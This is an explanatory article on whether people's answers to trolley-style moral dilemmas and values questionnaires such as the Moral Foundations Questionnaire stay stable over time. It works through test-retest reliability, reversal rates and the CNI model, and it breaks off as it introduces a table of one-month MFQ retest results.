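# Do answers to moral dilemmas and values questionnaires reveal stable values?

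## Moral quizzes and how their stability is measured

Psychologists usually measure a person's moral values by asking questions. Some questions describe an emergency in a short story, and the respondent says what someone in the story ought to do. Others are general statements about right and wrong, which the respondent rates on a scale from disagreement to agreement. Researchers then add up or average the answers and treat the result as a measure of something lasting in the person, such as how much weight they give to loyalty. Magazines and websites do much the same with less care. All of them assume that the values behind the answers remain stable for a while. Scattered studies going back at least to the 1970s have tested this assumption, mostly by putting the same questions to the same people again, and sometimes by changing the wording or comparing the answers with real choices.

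Researchers have recently begun asking language models the same questions. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text until it can continue almost any passage. The passage can end in a question, so a researcher can paste in an item from a human questionnaire and record the reply.

The best-known question in moral quizzes goes back to the philosopher Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley is speeding towards five people, and the only way to save them is to throw a switch that diverts it onto another track, where it will kill one person. Suppose Ruth takes a quiz online and answers that she should throw the switch. The results page labels her a utilitarian, meaning someone who believes the right act is whichever one produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone equally. What would have to be true for that label to still fit Ruth next month?

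For her answers to reveal stable values, Ruth would at least have to give the same answer to the same question. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) argue that if moral values steer people's judgments, people should judge exactly the same scenario in the same way on two occasions a week apart. Nobody criticises a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next, but people expect an explanation from someone who calls capital punishment immoral today and acceptable tomorrow. If Ruth changed her mind because she heard a good argument in the meantime, most philosophers would be pleased. But if she changed it for no reason, her answer on any one day is weak evidence of a trait.

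### The main instruments

The trolley story is a sacrificial dilemma, a scenario in which harming one or a few people would prevent harm to more. In Footbridge, one of many variants, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a stranger into its path. Some researchers accept only a yes or a no, while Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" (1) to "Definitely should not do it" (7), with "Neither" at the midpoint.

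Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, built the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale because they thought dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others measured only part of what utilitarians believe. They began with 94 statements, asked eleven moral philosophers to review them, including the utilitarian Peter Singer, and used the answers of 960 people to cut the list to nine. Four statements concern what they call instrumental harm, for example that torturing an innocent person is permissible if it would yield the information needed to stop a bomb from killing hundreds. The other five concern impartial beneficence, for example that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone with kidney failure, since one healthy kidney is enough to live on. Respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7.

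The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (MFQ) by Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008) is broader, and is meant to measure the whole range of moral concerns. *Mapping the Moral Domain*, by Graham, Nosek and colleagues (2011), criticizes earlier tests of moral competence for covering only empathy and justice. In the first half of the MFQ, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are to their judgments of right and wrong, such as whether someone was cruel or showed a lack of loyalty. In the second half, they agree or disagree with statements such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue." Six items belong to each of five "foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each answer is worth 0 to 5 points, so a respondent gets five scores between 0 and 30. Two further items serve only to catch people who are not paying attention, for example by asking whether it is morally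 relevant that someone was good at maths.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's questionnaires cover values in general, including some, like achievement and security, that few people would call moral. In one widely used version, each item briefly describes a person, such as one who thinks it is important that everyone in the world be treated equally. Respondents say how much that person is like them.

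An older tradition, which comes from Lawrence Kohlberg, scores people's reasons instead of their verdicts. Kohlberg held that moral thinking develops through a fixed series of stages. *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) describes the tradition's standard example, the Heinz dilemma. Heinz's wife is dying of cancer, and a druggist charges $2,000 for a dose of the one drug that might save her, ten times what it costs him. Heinz can raise only half the price, so he breaks in and steals the drug. Kohlberg cared little whether people said Heinz should have done this. A child who says Heinz was wrong because he will get punished is at stage 1, while an adult who says he was wrong because society would collapse if everyone broke laws for good reasons is at stage 4.

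Kohlberg's Moral Judgment Interview relies on trained scorers to sort people's free answers to dilemma stories. The Sociomoral Reflection Measure doesn't use stories. *Sociomoral Reasoning in Adults with ADHD* describes a short form with eleven questions, such as how important it is to keep promises to friends, and respondents have to justify each answer. In the Defining Issues Test, respondents rate and rank ready-made considerations, so nobody has to interpret free answers.

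### Four meanings of "stable values"

Ruth's values could be stable in at least four ways.

- She gives the same answer to the same question next month.
- She keeps her place among other respondents. If Ruth was more willing than most people to sacrifice the one, she still is, even if everyone (Ruth included) has meanwhile become more cautious.
- She gives the same answer when somebody rewords the question or puts another dilemma in front of it. A change of answer that comes only from wording or order, with the morally relevant facts left alone, is a framing effect.
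- She acts as her answers suggest when a choice of that kind comes up in real life.

Responses can be stable in some ways and unstable in others, in almost any combination. Someone may repeat an answer for ten years because the question is always worded the same way. Another person may waver between "probably" and "definitely" on a questionnaire but behave very consistently. Psychologists most often report test-retest reliability, which measures whether respondents keep their positions relative to one another. Readers tend to mistake it for a measure of whether people repeat their answers.

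### True scores and error

Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the scores that the same respondents get on the same instrument on two occasions. The usual way to make sense of it is a very simple model:

observed score = true score + error

Ruth's true score is the average she would get if she could take the test repeatedly without remembering it. The error is whatever pushes an answer above or below that average, such as tiredness, a misread word or the news that morning. If the errors on the two occasions are unrelated, the retest correlation r equals the share of the variance (the standard measure of spread) in scores that comes from true differences between people. An r of .66 then means that 66% of the variance reflects lasting differences and 34% reflects measurement error. Unlike most correlations, r does not need to be squared here.

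The figure of .66 is a realistic one, since Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found it as the average for single sacrificial dilemmas over about a week. Suppose that answers on their seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of measurement, which is the typical distance between one answer and the respondent's true score, is then

standard deviation × √(1 − r) = 2 × √.34 ≈ 1.2 points

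How often Ruth's answers change sides depends on her true score. If it is 3, a mild "should do it", and errors follow a bell curve, roughly one answer in five will land on the "should not" side of the midpoint. If it is 1.5, fewer than one in fifty will. These figures are rough because real answers come in whole points and cannot fall below 1, but they suggest that a label based on one answer is fairly safe for people with extreme views but not at all safe for people near the middle.

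Asking more often helps, because errors partly cancel while the true score stays in place. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k sittings:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With three sittings, the reliability of the average score is 3 × .66 / (1 + 2 × .66), or about .85, and the typical error drops from 1.2 points to 0.7. Ruth would need five sittings to raise the reliability above .90.

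The same formula applies to the number of items in a questionnaire. An average over six statements is steadier than an average over two, so a shortened test can make people look inconsistent when the test is at fault. Jonathan Haidt, who co-created the MFQ, raised this objection on the website of his book *The Righteous Mind* against a paper that had measured each foundation with two items. He argued that with scales that short, moral foundations will look unstable whether they are or not, and said that he and his colleagues would not endorse a version with fewer than 20 items in all. The formula supports his objection. *The Effect of Moral Congruence of Calls to Action* gives .69 as the published internal consistency of the six care items, and for two items of average quality the formula predicts about .43.

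Internal consistency is how far the items of one questionnaire agree with one another within a single sitting, and it is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha. Researchers like it because it takes only one session, but it is a poor substitute for a retest. A respondent's harsh mood that day may push all their answers in the same direction, which makes the items agree more. A high alpha can also mean that the items are nearly the same question reworded. *Risk perception and behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic* points out that the MFQ's designers instead chose items to span each concern, although this somewhat reduced internal consistency. The loyalty items, for example, include both love of country and standing by relatives who have done wrong, and many people feel strongly about only one of those.

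Internal consistency and retest stability do differ in practice. *The moral justification scale* reports an alpha of .75 for its care subscale and .64 for its justice subscale, but retest correlations over about two weeks were .61 for care and .69 for justice. The justice subscale was therefore, if anything, more stable despite its lower internal consistency. This difference is weak evidence because the retest sample was probably small: a correlation of .61 that reaches only the 5% level of significance suggests that fewer than twenty people took the retest.

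### What a retest correlation can hide

Psychologists often treat a reliability of .70 as the line between adequate and inadequate, and published figures for the MFQ fall on both sides of it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong call the line "only a convention", and it has no special mathematical significance. On the seven-point scale, the typical error is 1.1 points at a reliability of .70 and 1.2 points at .66. How much error is tolerable depends on how the scores are used. A researcher who compares the average answers of two groups of 500 people can tolerate a lot of error because most of it cancels within each group. Error in one person's score doesn't cancel this way, so labeling Ruth individually requires a more reliable test. The test would need a reliability of about .94 to reduce the typical error of her score to half a point.

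Memory can raise the retest correlation. Respondents who remember last week's answers may repeat them, mistakes included, so the errors on the two occasions are no longer independent. If half the variance in a test is error, the retest correlation would be .50 with independent errors. If memory makes the errors correlate at .40, it would be .70, high enough for the test to pass even though half its variance is error. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names between sittings so that fewer participants would recognise the stories. Waiting longer also weakens memory, but it gives people time to change their minds for good reasons, and in a simple two-occasion correlation a real change of mind in some respondents looks just like error.

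A correlation is also unaffected when everyone's answer shifts by the same amount. Suppose half of a group answers 2 in March and the other half answers 3, and by April everyone has moved up three points, to 5 or 6. The correlation is a perfect 1, yet everyone has gone from "should" to "should not". When nearly everyone gives the same answer, on the other hand, a few small changes can make r low because there is so little spread between people. A plain count of changed answers has neither problem. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong have a different reason for reporting such counts alongside their correlations. They find it difficult to say whether a correlation below .70 means that judgments do not rest on stable values. One of their counts is the share of respondents whose answer crosses the midpoint of the scale, which they call a rating reversal.

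### What noise does to other findings

Retest figures for the Kohlberg-style tests vary a lot. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite .44 for the Moral Judgment Interview, from a 1977 study, and .72 for the short form of the Sociomoral Reflection Measure. *Is It Still Double Edged?* cites .88 for the same short form. Such a gap can arise because reliability depends on the population tested as well as on the test. A sample that runs from ten-year-olds to adults contains larger true differences than a class of students, so the same amount of error yields a higher correlation.

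The .44 should also be read with its age in mind, because careless or inconsistent scoring adds error when respondents talk freely and someone else assigns the stage. Kohlberg's group later introduced a stricter seventeen-step procedure, and Elm and Weber (1994), in *Measuring Moral Judgment*, judge its reliability well within acceptable limits. They put the reliability of the Defining Issues Test, which needs no human scorer, at .70 to .80. None of these figures shows that people repeat their verdicts. Ruth could decide in March that Heinz should steal the drug and in April that he should not, give reasons of the same stage both times, and be scored as perfectly stable.

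Low reliability has a further cost, which is that it shrinks every correlation between the test and anything else. The attenuation formula gives the amount:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the Moral Judgment Interview and the Sociomoral Reflection Measure captured exactly the same trait, their true correlation would be 1. But with reliabilities of .44 and .72, a researcher who gave both to the same people would find a correlation of only about .56, and might wrongly conclude that the tests measure different things. The same applies to studies of conduct. If trolley answers have a reliability of .66, a single observed act has a reliability of .40, and the true correlation between them is .50, the observed correlation will be about .26. So a weak link between answers and behaviour may mean that the answers have little to do with behaviour,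 or only that both measurements are noisy. Researchers need reliability figures for both measurements to tell which.

### Repeatable and still wrong

An instrument is valid if it measures what its makers say it measures, and a perfectly repeatable one can still be invalid. A quiz that identified utilitarians by their shoe size would give very stable results without measuring their moral views. The trolley quiz has a milder validity problem. Kahane and colleagues point out that philosophers invented trolley cases to explore puzzles within theories of duties and rights, not to separate utilitarians from their opponents. Utilitarianism implies a willingness to sacrifice one person to save several, but people can be willing for other reasons. Several studies have found this willingness more often in people with psychopathic traits, who are not known for impartial concern. Earlier work by the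 same group found that people more willing to make the sacrifice were no more willing, and sometimes less willing, to give money to the distant poor or to treat foreigners and compatriots alike.

Kahane and colleagues then tested their scale on 282 people, who also rated how much they agreed with an explicit statement of utilitarian ethics. Agreement correlated at .37 with impartial beneficence but only .16 with instrumental harm, which trolley answers are supposed to measure. They split respondents at the midpoint of each subscale and called the 50 who scored high on both "utilitarians" and the 118 who scored low on both "deontologists" (roughly, people who think that duties and rights limit what one may do for the greater good). They called the 67 who scored high on beneficence and low on harm "impartials". They chose these names for convenience, since they think that few if any people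 outside philosophy are utilitarians in the full sense. We can't tell which group Ruth belongs to from her one answer about a switch.

Their data don't fit the theory perfectly. People who scored higher on instrumental harm were more willing to accept the sacrifice in three such dilemmas (r = .32), but so were people who scored higher on impartial beneficence (r = .21), and the difference between the correlations was not statistically significant. The three dilemmas had an internal consistency of .74. If the harm subscale was equally consistent, correcting for measurement error would raise the .32 correlation only to about .43, so even two measures of the same narrow attitude overlap only in part.

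Wording and order also affect validity, in a way that a retest may not detect. Researchers have usually looked for such context effects by asking twice and comparing the answers. Hagner, Randall and Geoghegan (1996), in *Context effects in ethical evaluations*, object that this misses part of the effect. If reading the Footbridge case just before the switch case makes Ruth more reluctant to throw the switch, the same order will probably have the same effect next month. Her two answers will match, even though the order influenced both. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave each participant the dilemmas in a random order and kept that order for the second sitting, so any lasting effect of order in their study would have counted as stability.

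## The same trolley-type dilemmas, asked again after a week or a month

Psychologists used sacrificial dilemmas for years before checking whether people answer them the same way twice. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong knew of only one earlier study that had tested this directly, *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017) by Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues. In its first part, 122 adults said yes or no to the sacrifice in each of five dilemmas, then answered the same five again at least eight days later. The researchers averaged each person's answers within a session, and the averages from the two sessions correlated at .66. With a sample of that size, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly .55 to .75.

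Two more studies, with 130 and 327 participants, looked at consistency across situations. Each participant made 32 judgments in eight contexts known to make people more or less willing to accept a sacrifice. People who accepted more sacrifices than others in one context tended to do so in the rest, and consistency was nearly perfect once the researchers combined many answers. Helzer and colleagues interpreted this to mean that context affects how people apply a principle to a particular case, but people who are more utilitarian than others stay that way. They disagreed with psychologists who had argued that context effects cast doubt on whether people have durable moral principles at all.

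These results concern averages and relative standing, which can stay the same even when individual answers change. Suppose Ruth accepts the sacrifice in two of the five dilemmas in March and in two different ones in April. Her average is the same both times, although four of her five answers have changed.

### How many single answers changed

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked at the answers one by one. They recruited 461 people online, nearly all of them British, and had 288 left after removing those who dropped out or failed an attention check. Participants rated whether someone should cause one person's death so that five others could live in each of six dilemmas, then rated the same six again 6 to 8 days later.

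| Dilemma | Retest correlation | Ratings that changed | Ratings that reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby | .74 | 51% | 12% |
| Footbridge | .72 | 48% | 10% |
| Expedition | .66 | 55% | 16% |
| Shark | .62 | 55% | 16% |
| Transplant | .61 | 30% | 8% |
| Gas | .55 | 56% | 20% |
| Average | .66 | 49% | 14% |

About half of the ratings changed, by nearly two points on average. The rating crossed the midpoint in 14% of cases, moved from "Neither" to one side in 6%, and moved from one side to "Neither" in 5%. So the verdict itself changed in about a quarter of cases, and the other changes only made it stronger or weaker.

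The Transplant row shows the fewest changed ratings but the second-lowest correlation. Most participants probably gave similar answers to this dilemma, and a correlation is lower when people's answers differ little from one another.

About one participant in seven would "test one way one week, but a different way the next", as the researchers put it. They consider this unacceptable for studies that use a single dilemma to measure how utilitarian someone is, as some do. The average reversal covered 3.6 points on a seven-point scale. That is a larger change than a move from 3 to 5, and the researchers acknowledge that people who give those two answers may be undecided. The rate of reversals might be even higher with yes-or-no questions, because people who answered "Neither" in one of the weeks would have had to pick a side.

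Other reviewers have also been unimpressed with dilemmas as tests of individuals. In *To kill or not to kill*, Ni, Burns and colleagues (2023) examined 20 studies that developed or checked measures of life-and-death moral decisions. They judged only two measures psychometrically sound, the Defining Issues Test and the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, and neither is scored from verdicts on trolley cases.

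### How both readings can be right

One research team reports robust individual differences and the other reports that many people change sides. Both can be right, because the same data can show a clear ordering of people, from more to less willing to sacrifice, even when many individual answers flip. A retest correlation of .66 more or less guarantees reversals. If a dilemma divides people evenly and their answers follow a bell curve, about 27% of them will land on opposite sides of the midpoint in the two sessions. The observed rate was lower, partly because some people chose "Neither" and presumably also because most dilemmas do not divide people evenly.

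The reversals were also spread across many participants. Over the six dilemmas, 46% of participants never reversed, 33% reversed once, 16% twice and about 5% more than twice. If every participant had the same 14% chance of reversing on each dilemma, the figures would be about 40%, 40%, 16% and 4%. Slightly more participants than this never reversed, as one would expect if some hold strong views, but there is no sign that a small group made most of the reversals. Only 5% of participants repeated all six ratings exactly.

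Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's .66 is the average correlation for single dilemmas rated on a seven-point scale, while Helzer and colleagues got their earlier .66 by correlating averages of five yes-or-no answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong are therefore a bit generous in calling their result a replication. Averages are usually more stable than the single answers in them, so the single answers in the older study probably correlated below .66. Yes-or-no answers are also cruder than ratings, which may account for some of that difference.

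### Changes of mind with and without reasons

These changes need not be worrying if people had thought their answers over. Changes without a reason are a particular problem for the many philosophers who use reflective equilibrium, a method of testing moral theories against judgments about individual cases and adjusting both until they fit together. If someone approves of an act and a week later condemns the same act in the same circumstances, the two judgments cannot both be correct. If a good argument changed the person's mind, that would be grounds for trusting the later judgment. Without such a reason, it is hard to see why either judgment should count as evidence for a theory.

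To find out which kind of change this was, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited everyone back for a third round after another 6 to 8 days, and 241 people gave usable answers. The average correlation with the previous week's ratings was .74, and 12% of ratings reversed. The researchers then tested in three ways whether people had changed their minds for reasons.

The researchers first tested whether changes in ratings persisted, since a person who has been persuaded of something normally stays persuaded for more than a week. When participants had reversed a rating between the first two rounds, the odds that they would reverse it again between the second and third were almost five times as high as for other ratings. For changes of any size, the odds were about three times as high. The researchers concluded that changes did not generally persist.

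This conclusion may be too strong. Combined with the overall reversal rates, odds of that size imply that roughly three in ten of the reversed ratings crossed back a week later. If every answer had been a fresh random draw around an unchanging view, the third answer would have matched the first as often as the second, and nearly half of the reversed ratings should have crossed back. Some changes therefore seem to have lasted. This doesn't show that reasons caused them, because participants who remembered last week's answer and repeated it would produce the same pattern.

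The second test checked whether more reflective people changed their judgments more, as they should if reflection drives the changes. It measured how willing people are to consider evidence against their own beliefs, how much they enjoy difficult thinking, and how well they do on the Cognitive Reflection Test. That test consists of arithmetic problems with tempting wrong answers, such as finding the price of a ball when a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. None of the three measures predicted whether ratings moved, and only two predicted reversals, both weakly. People who enjoyed difficult thinking reversed slightly more, while people who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test reversed slightly less. The scale for enjoyment of thinking had an internal consistency of only .47, so its result is weak evidence either way.

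When the researchers asked, nearly half of the participants (46.5%) said they had thought about the scenarios or discussed them with someone outside the study, and 16.2% said they had changed their mind about at least one as a result. The people who reported changing their mind accounted for 16.7% of all changed ratings and 18.8% of reversals between the first two rounds. These shares may overstate the support for the reasons hypothesis, because they include every change by these people, whether or not they had a reason for it. The shares are also close to the group's 16.2% share of the sample, so people who reported a change of mind changed their ratings about as often as everyone else.

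People are often wrong about why they judge as they do, as the authors acknowledge, so some participants may have had reasons they could not report. Rehren's earlier *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) also found that reasons did not easily explain the changes, and that different types of moral judgment were about equally stable. It therefore seems likely that most of the change from week to week is not reasoned revision, although none of the three tests would establish this alone.

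Prompting people to think about reasons can change their answers to moral dilemmas. According to PsyPost's *reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski found that participants told to think about reasons for their choices paid more attention to moral norms. Without a prompt, most people apparently don't reconsider trolley dilemmas in an ordinary week.

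### Noise, moods and artificial stories

The results also don't support the idea that ratings changed because participants had become more confident by the second round. Greater confidence should have moved ratings towards the ends of the scale, but among ratings that changed and stayed on the same side of the midpoint, 45% became more extreme and 55% became less extreme.

Another possibility is that the dilemmas are unusually hard, since they are designed to set one moral concern against another. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared their correlations with published figures for other moral instruments and found nothing unusual about the dilemmas, though the other studies used different scales and longer gaps between tests. Real moral commitments may also be more stable than judgments about invented emergencies. In five longitudinal studies of attitudes towards 19 topics, Luttrell and Togans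 (2021) found that the more people regarded an attitude as a moral matter, the more stable it was, even after accounting for how certain they felt and how important they found the topic. The size of the effect varied by topic. Most people have never had to take a position on pushing a stranger off a footbridge, so they may have no settled attitude about it.

The study could not rule out two remaining explanations. The first is measurement error. People's real judgments may be steady but recorded badly, because participants misread a sentence or do not take the task seriously. The second is that passing circumstances, such as tiredness or mood, change the judgments themselves. The study did not record anything about the circumstances in which people answered, so we cannot tell how much they matter.

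The distinction between a slip of the mouse and a bad mood matters little for labelling Ruth, because both push her answer away from her usual view and the true-score model counts both as error. It matters more to a philosopher, because a sincere verdict that depends on how well somebody slept is a poor basis for a theory, while a slip of the mouse isn't evidence about the quality of moral judgment.

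Repeating the questions within minutes reduces the role of outside circumstances. Surdina and Sanborn (2017), in *Temporal variability in moral value judgement*, did this with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire instead of dilemmas. Eighty psychology students, 14 of whom the researchers later excluded, answered the whole questionnaire six times in a session of 20 to 25 minutes. The students moved a slider instead of choosing a number, which made it harder to repeat an answer from memory. The order of the questions changed every time, and after the fourth round the students took a six-minute break to do a word-search puzzle.

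The students' answers varied even though nobody had learned anything new. Each student's answers varied clearly less than answers differed between students, and the averages were stable after the first round, when the questions were new. Surdina and Sanborn tested whether the remaining variation was just imprecise use of the slider. If it was, they reasoned, one random process should describe the variation in all the answers. Two separate processes fit better, one for care and fairness and another for loyalty, authority and purity. They concluded that moral values themselves fluctuate from moment to moment.

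The evidence for this last step is thin. The students rated care and fairness at 70 or more out of 100 on average, and the other three foundations between 42 and 51. If some of them gradually changed how they used the upper part of the slider, that could look like a separate process for care and fairness. The sample was also small and homogeneous. Still, the experiment shows that some of the variation occurs within less than a week and without any noticeable change in circumstances.

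### Splitting an answer into three parts

Even a perfectly repeatable answer to a trolley problem is ambiguous. Someone who would push the stranger may care a lot about saving five lives, or may care little about the rule against killing. They may also just prefer doing something to standing by. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, review a method for separating these possibilities, the CNI model. It describes a person's answers with three numbers between 0 and 1:

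- C, sensitivity to consequences;
- N, sensitivity to moral norms;
- I, a general preference for inaction, where .5 is neutral and higher values mean that the person leans towards doing nothing.

To estimate them, researchers need four versions of each dilemma. In one example, the respondent is the director of a hospital in a developing country where a foreign student has caught a rare virus. In two versions, a medicine would stop the virus from spreading, but its side effects would kill the student. Giving her the medicine breaks a norm in both, but it does more good than harm if the virus is deadly to children and old people, and more harm than good if the virus only causes stomach cramps. In the other two versions, the student will die unless the director lets her leave quarantine and go home for treatment, which risks spreading the virus. Here a norm (save her life) calls for action,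 and the benefits of letting her go outweigh the costs if the virus only causes cramps, but not if it is deadly.

The model then treats each answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability C, the person does whatever has the better consequences. Otherwise, with probability N, they follow the norm. If neither applies, they choose inaction with probability I and action with probability 1 − I. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, give the resulting equations for the chance of choosing action:

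norm forbids action, benefits exceed costs: C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

norm forbids action, costs exceed benefits: (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

norm requires action, benefits exceed costs: C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

norm requires action, costs exceed benefits: (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Suppose that Ruth has C = .3, N = .4 and I = .5. The last term, which appears in all four equations, is .7 × .6 × .5 = .21, and (1 − C)N is .7 × .4 = .28. She will then choose action at these rates:

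| | Benefits exceed costs | Costs exceed benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids action | .51 | .21 |
| Norm requires action | .79 | .49 |

We can calculate C, N and I from the table. Her rate is .30 higher in the left column than in the right, so C = .30. It is .28 higher in the bottom row than in the top, and dividing .28 by 1 − C gives N = .4. The rate of .21 then determines I. Because there are four rates and only three unknowns, the data may not fit the model, for instance if consequences matter much more in one row than in the other.

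A standard trolley problem corresponds only to the top left cell. Suppose a second person has C = 0, N = 0 and I = .49, and so ignores consequences and norms and chooses action 51% of the time in every version. This person and Ruth are indistinguishable on trolley problems. The three numbers also help explain why people with stronger psychopathic traits are more willing to sacrifice one person for several. As Gawronski, Ng and Dale explain in *Moral-Dilemma Judgments*, these people have a lower C than others, so they are less concerned with the greater good. They look utilitarian on trolley problems because they also have a lower N and are less reluctant to act.

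In a study of American online workers by Luke and Gawronski, which Gawronski and Ng summarise, the correlations over one month were .81 for C, .84 for N and .41 for I. Those for C and N are clearly higher than the .66 for single dilemmas, even over an interval four times as long, partly because each number is calculated from many dilemmas. Researchers need many answers to calculate the numbers for an individual at all, and Gawronski and colleagues used 48 dilemmas because they considered the original set of 24 too small for this.

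The low figure for I is partly due to its inconsistency within each sitting, with alphas of .53 and .37 on the two occasions. The I parameter also comes last in the model. Consequences or norms settle 58% of Ruth's answers, so only the other 42% give any information about her preference for inaction.

### Baron and Goodwin's objections

High retest correlations for C and N are useful only if C and N measure what their names suggest. Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, doubt that they do. They object, partly on conceptual grounds, that the model misclassifies people who follow a clearly deontological rule such as "First, do no harm". A person who follows this rule strictly will avoid harmful action in every version of a dilemma, and the model would score this as a high I rather than as respect for a norm.

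Baron and Goodwin also argue that it is nearly impossible to swap action and inaction in a dilemma without changing anything else. In the model's transplant dilemma, the respondent is a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs. In the reversed version, the respondent could stop another surgeon from doing so. Most people think the duty not to kill is much stronger than the duty to prevent a killing, and overruling a colleague has its own consequences, such as weakening the chain of command. When Baron and Goodwin asked people which norms and consequences they saw in such dilemmas, many disagreed with the model's classification.

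Gawronski and colleagues concede that a general preference for inaction can be deontological, but say it is still a different pattern from one that changes with what the norm demands. In reply to the other objection, they say that the model only describes how answers vary, whatever people are thinking. They add that the model would fit badly if respondents did not react to the norms roughly as intended, and it fitted well in 21 of 23 published studies. They did find one bad item, about paying ransom for an abducted journalist, and advise others to drop it because answers to it were either unaffected by the intended norm or went against it. Without it, 23 of 24 earlier comparisons came out the same.

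In their response, Baron and Goodwin (2021) accept that the model fits fairly well but point out that a model can fit and still give wrong estimates. They worry mainly about answers that go against both the norm and the consequences, which they call "perverse". Many participants gave such answers to the hospital dilemma. In the first of the studies that introduced the model, 24% approved of giving the student a lethal medicine to spare others stomach cramps, and 48% would not approve of sending her home to save her life when the risk to others was cramps. It is hard to believe that so many people saw the case as the researchers did. Some may have thought, for example, that a hospital director must never break quarantine, which is also a norm.

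The model depends on such answers. Baron and Goodwin describe a clearer case, in which a health provider can offer everyone a cancer test that saves 1,000 lives or offer half its members, chosen at random, a better test that saves 1,100. In their experiment with cases like this, perverse answers largely disappeared. If they disappear completely and people split evenly between equal treatment and saving more lives, the equations give C = .5 and N = 1. The factor (1 − N) is then zero, so I drops out of all four equations and cannot be estimated.

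If some people habitually read quarantine rules into the hospital story, they will probably do so again a month later, and their scores will be stable. The retest figures of .81 and .84 are good evidence that people differ in some lasting way when they answer these dilemmas, but we can't tell from them whether people differ in how much they care about norms and consequences or in how they interpret ambiguous stories. Baron and Goodwin give decent grounds for suspecting that interpretation accounts for some of the difference.

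### When a total is steadier than its parts

Averaging over dilemmas usually produces a steadier score, but how much it helps depends on what the dilemmas have in common. Divide the variance of a single answer into three shares that add up to 1. One share, g, comes from a general willingness to sacrifice that affects every dilemma. Another, s, comes from lasting reactions to the particular story, such as a special horror of pushing people. The rest, e, is error. If the errors on different dilemmas are unrelated, the retest correlation of an average over k dilemmas is

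(g + s/k) / (g + s/k + e/k)

If single answers have a retest correlation of .66, the share of variance due to noise (e) is .34. Suppose a person's general tendency across dilemmas (g) accounts for .20 and their stable response to the particular dilemma (s) for .46. An average over six dilemmas would have a retest correlation of .83, and an average over 48 would reach .97. This is how Helzer and colleagues could find near-perfect consistency in combined judgments even if no single judgment was especially reliable.

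But adding dilemmas raises the correlation only to the extent that answers to them have something in common. If g were zero, the correlation would stay at .66 however many dilemmas people answered, because averaging would shrink the lasting reactions to particular stories as fast as it shrank the error.

The errors also have to be independent. A bad mood that makes Ruth harsher about every dilemma in a sitting does not cancel out. If such shared influences made up .10 of the .34, an average over six dilemmas would have a retest correlation of only .66, no better than a single answer, and even hundreds of dilemmas could not raise it above .67. This might be one reason the five-dilemma averages in the first study were not steadier. Spreading the questions over several days would fix this.

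A steady total is also weak evidence of a steady answer to any one dilemma. Suppose Ruth rates the six dilemmas 6, 7, 3, 3, 2 and 5 in one week and 6, 7, 5, 2, 3 and 3 in the next. Her total is 26 both times, and a researcher could fairly describe her as somewhat reluctant to sacrifice people, yet two of her six verdicts have reversed. To learn what she thinks about a particular dilemma, a researcher has to ask her about it several times, as other researchers have done with choices between kidney patients.

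## The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, repeated after weeks, months and years

A score that combines several related answers should be steadier than a single verdict on a trolley dilemma. The MFQ combines six answers for each of its five foundations, and most of its items are closer to ordinary life than trolley dilemmas are. Researchers have also waited much longer before repeating it, in one case two and a half years.

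### How the questionnaire works and what its authors changed

Each foundation has three relevance items and three statements to agree or disagree with, called judgment items. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) gives "whether or not some people were treated differently from others" as a relevance item for fairness, and "people should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed" as a judgment item for purity. Answers to the relevance items are really people's theories about how they make moral judgments, and those theories may be wrong. The designers added the judgment items partly for this reason.

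According to the scoring sheet of the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, politically moderate Americans average 20.2 out of 30 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity. Liberals score a bit higher on care and fairness and much lower on the other three, and conservatives generally show the opposite pattern.

The MFQ's five scores may not correspond to five distinct foundations. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, tested the existing models of the MFQ on 2,271 people and found that none fitted adequately. Their own model separates loyalty to clan from loyalty to country, and purity from sanctity. Someone could therefore become less loyal to their country and more loyal to their family, yet keep the same loyalty score. The review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (2026) also found little evidence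 that the five-part structure holds outside Western societies.

Atari and colleagues, who include two of the original designers, accepted much of this criticism. They wrote new items for the MFQ-2 and tested them in 25 populations, with 3,360 people in the first study, 3,902 in the second and 1,410 in the third. The new version has six statements for each of six foundations, which respondents rate from 1 to 5, and no relevance items. It divides fairness into equality and proportionality, because someone can believe that rewards should match contributions and still want to reduce inequality. An old fairness score and a new equality score therefore measure different things, and a difference between them does not show that the person has changed.

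### A month apart

Graham and colleagues gave the original MFQ to 123 students twice, on average 37 days apart. Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa (*Mapping morality with a compass*, 2019) did the same with 137 adults, a month apart, and got clearly lower correlations. Rehren tabulates both sets of results. The last column below shows the correlations expected if the students had answered half as many items per foundation.

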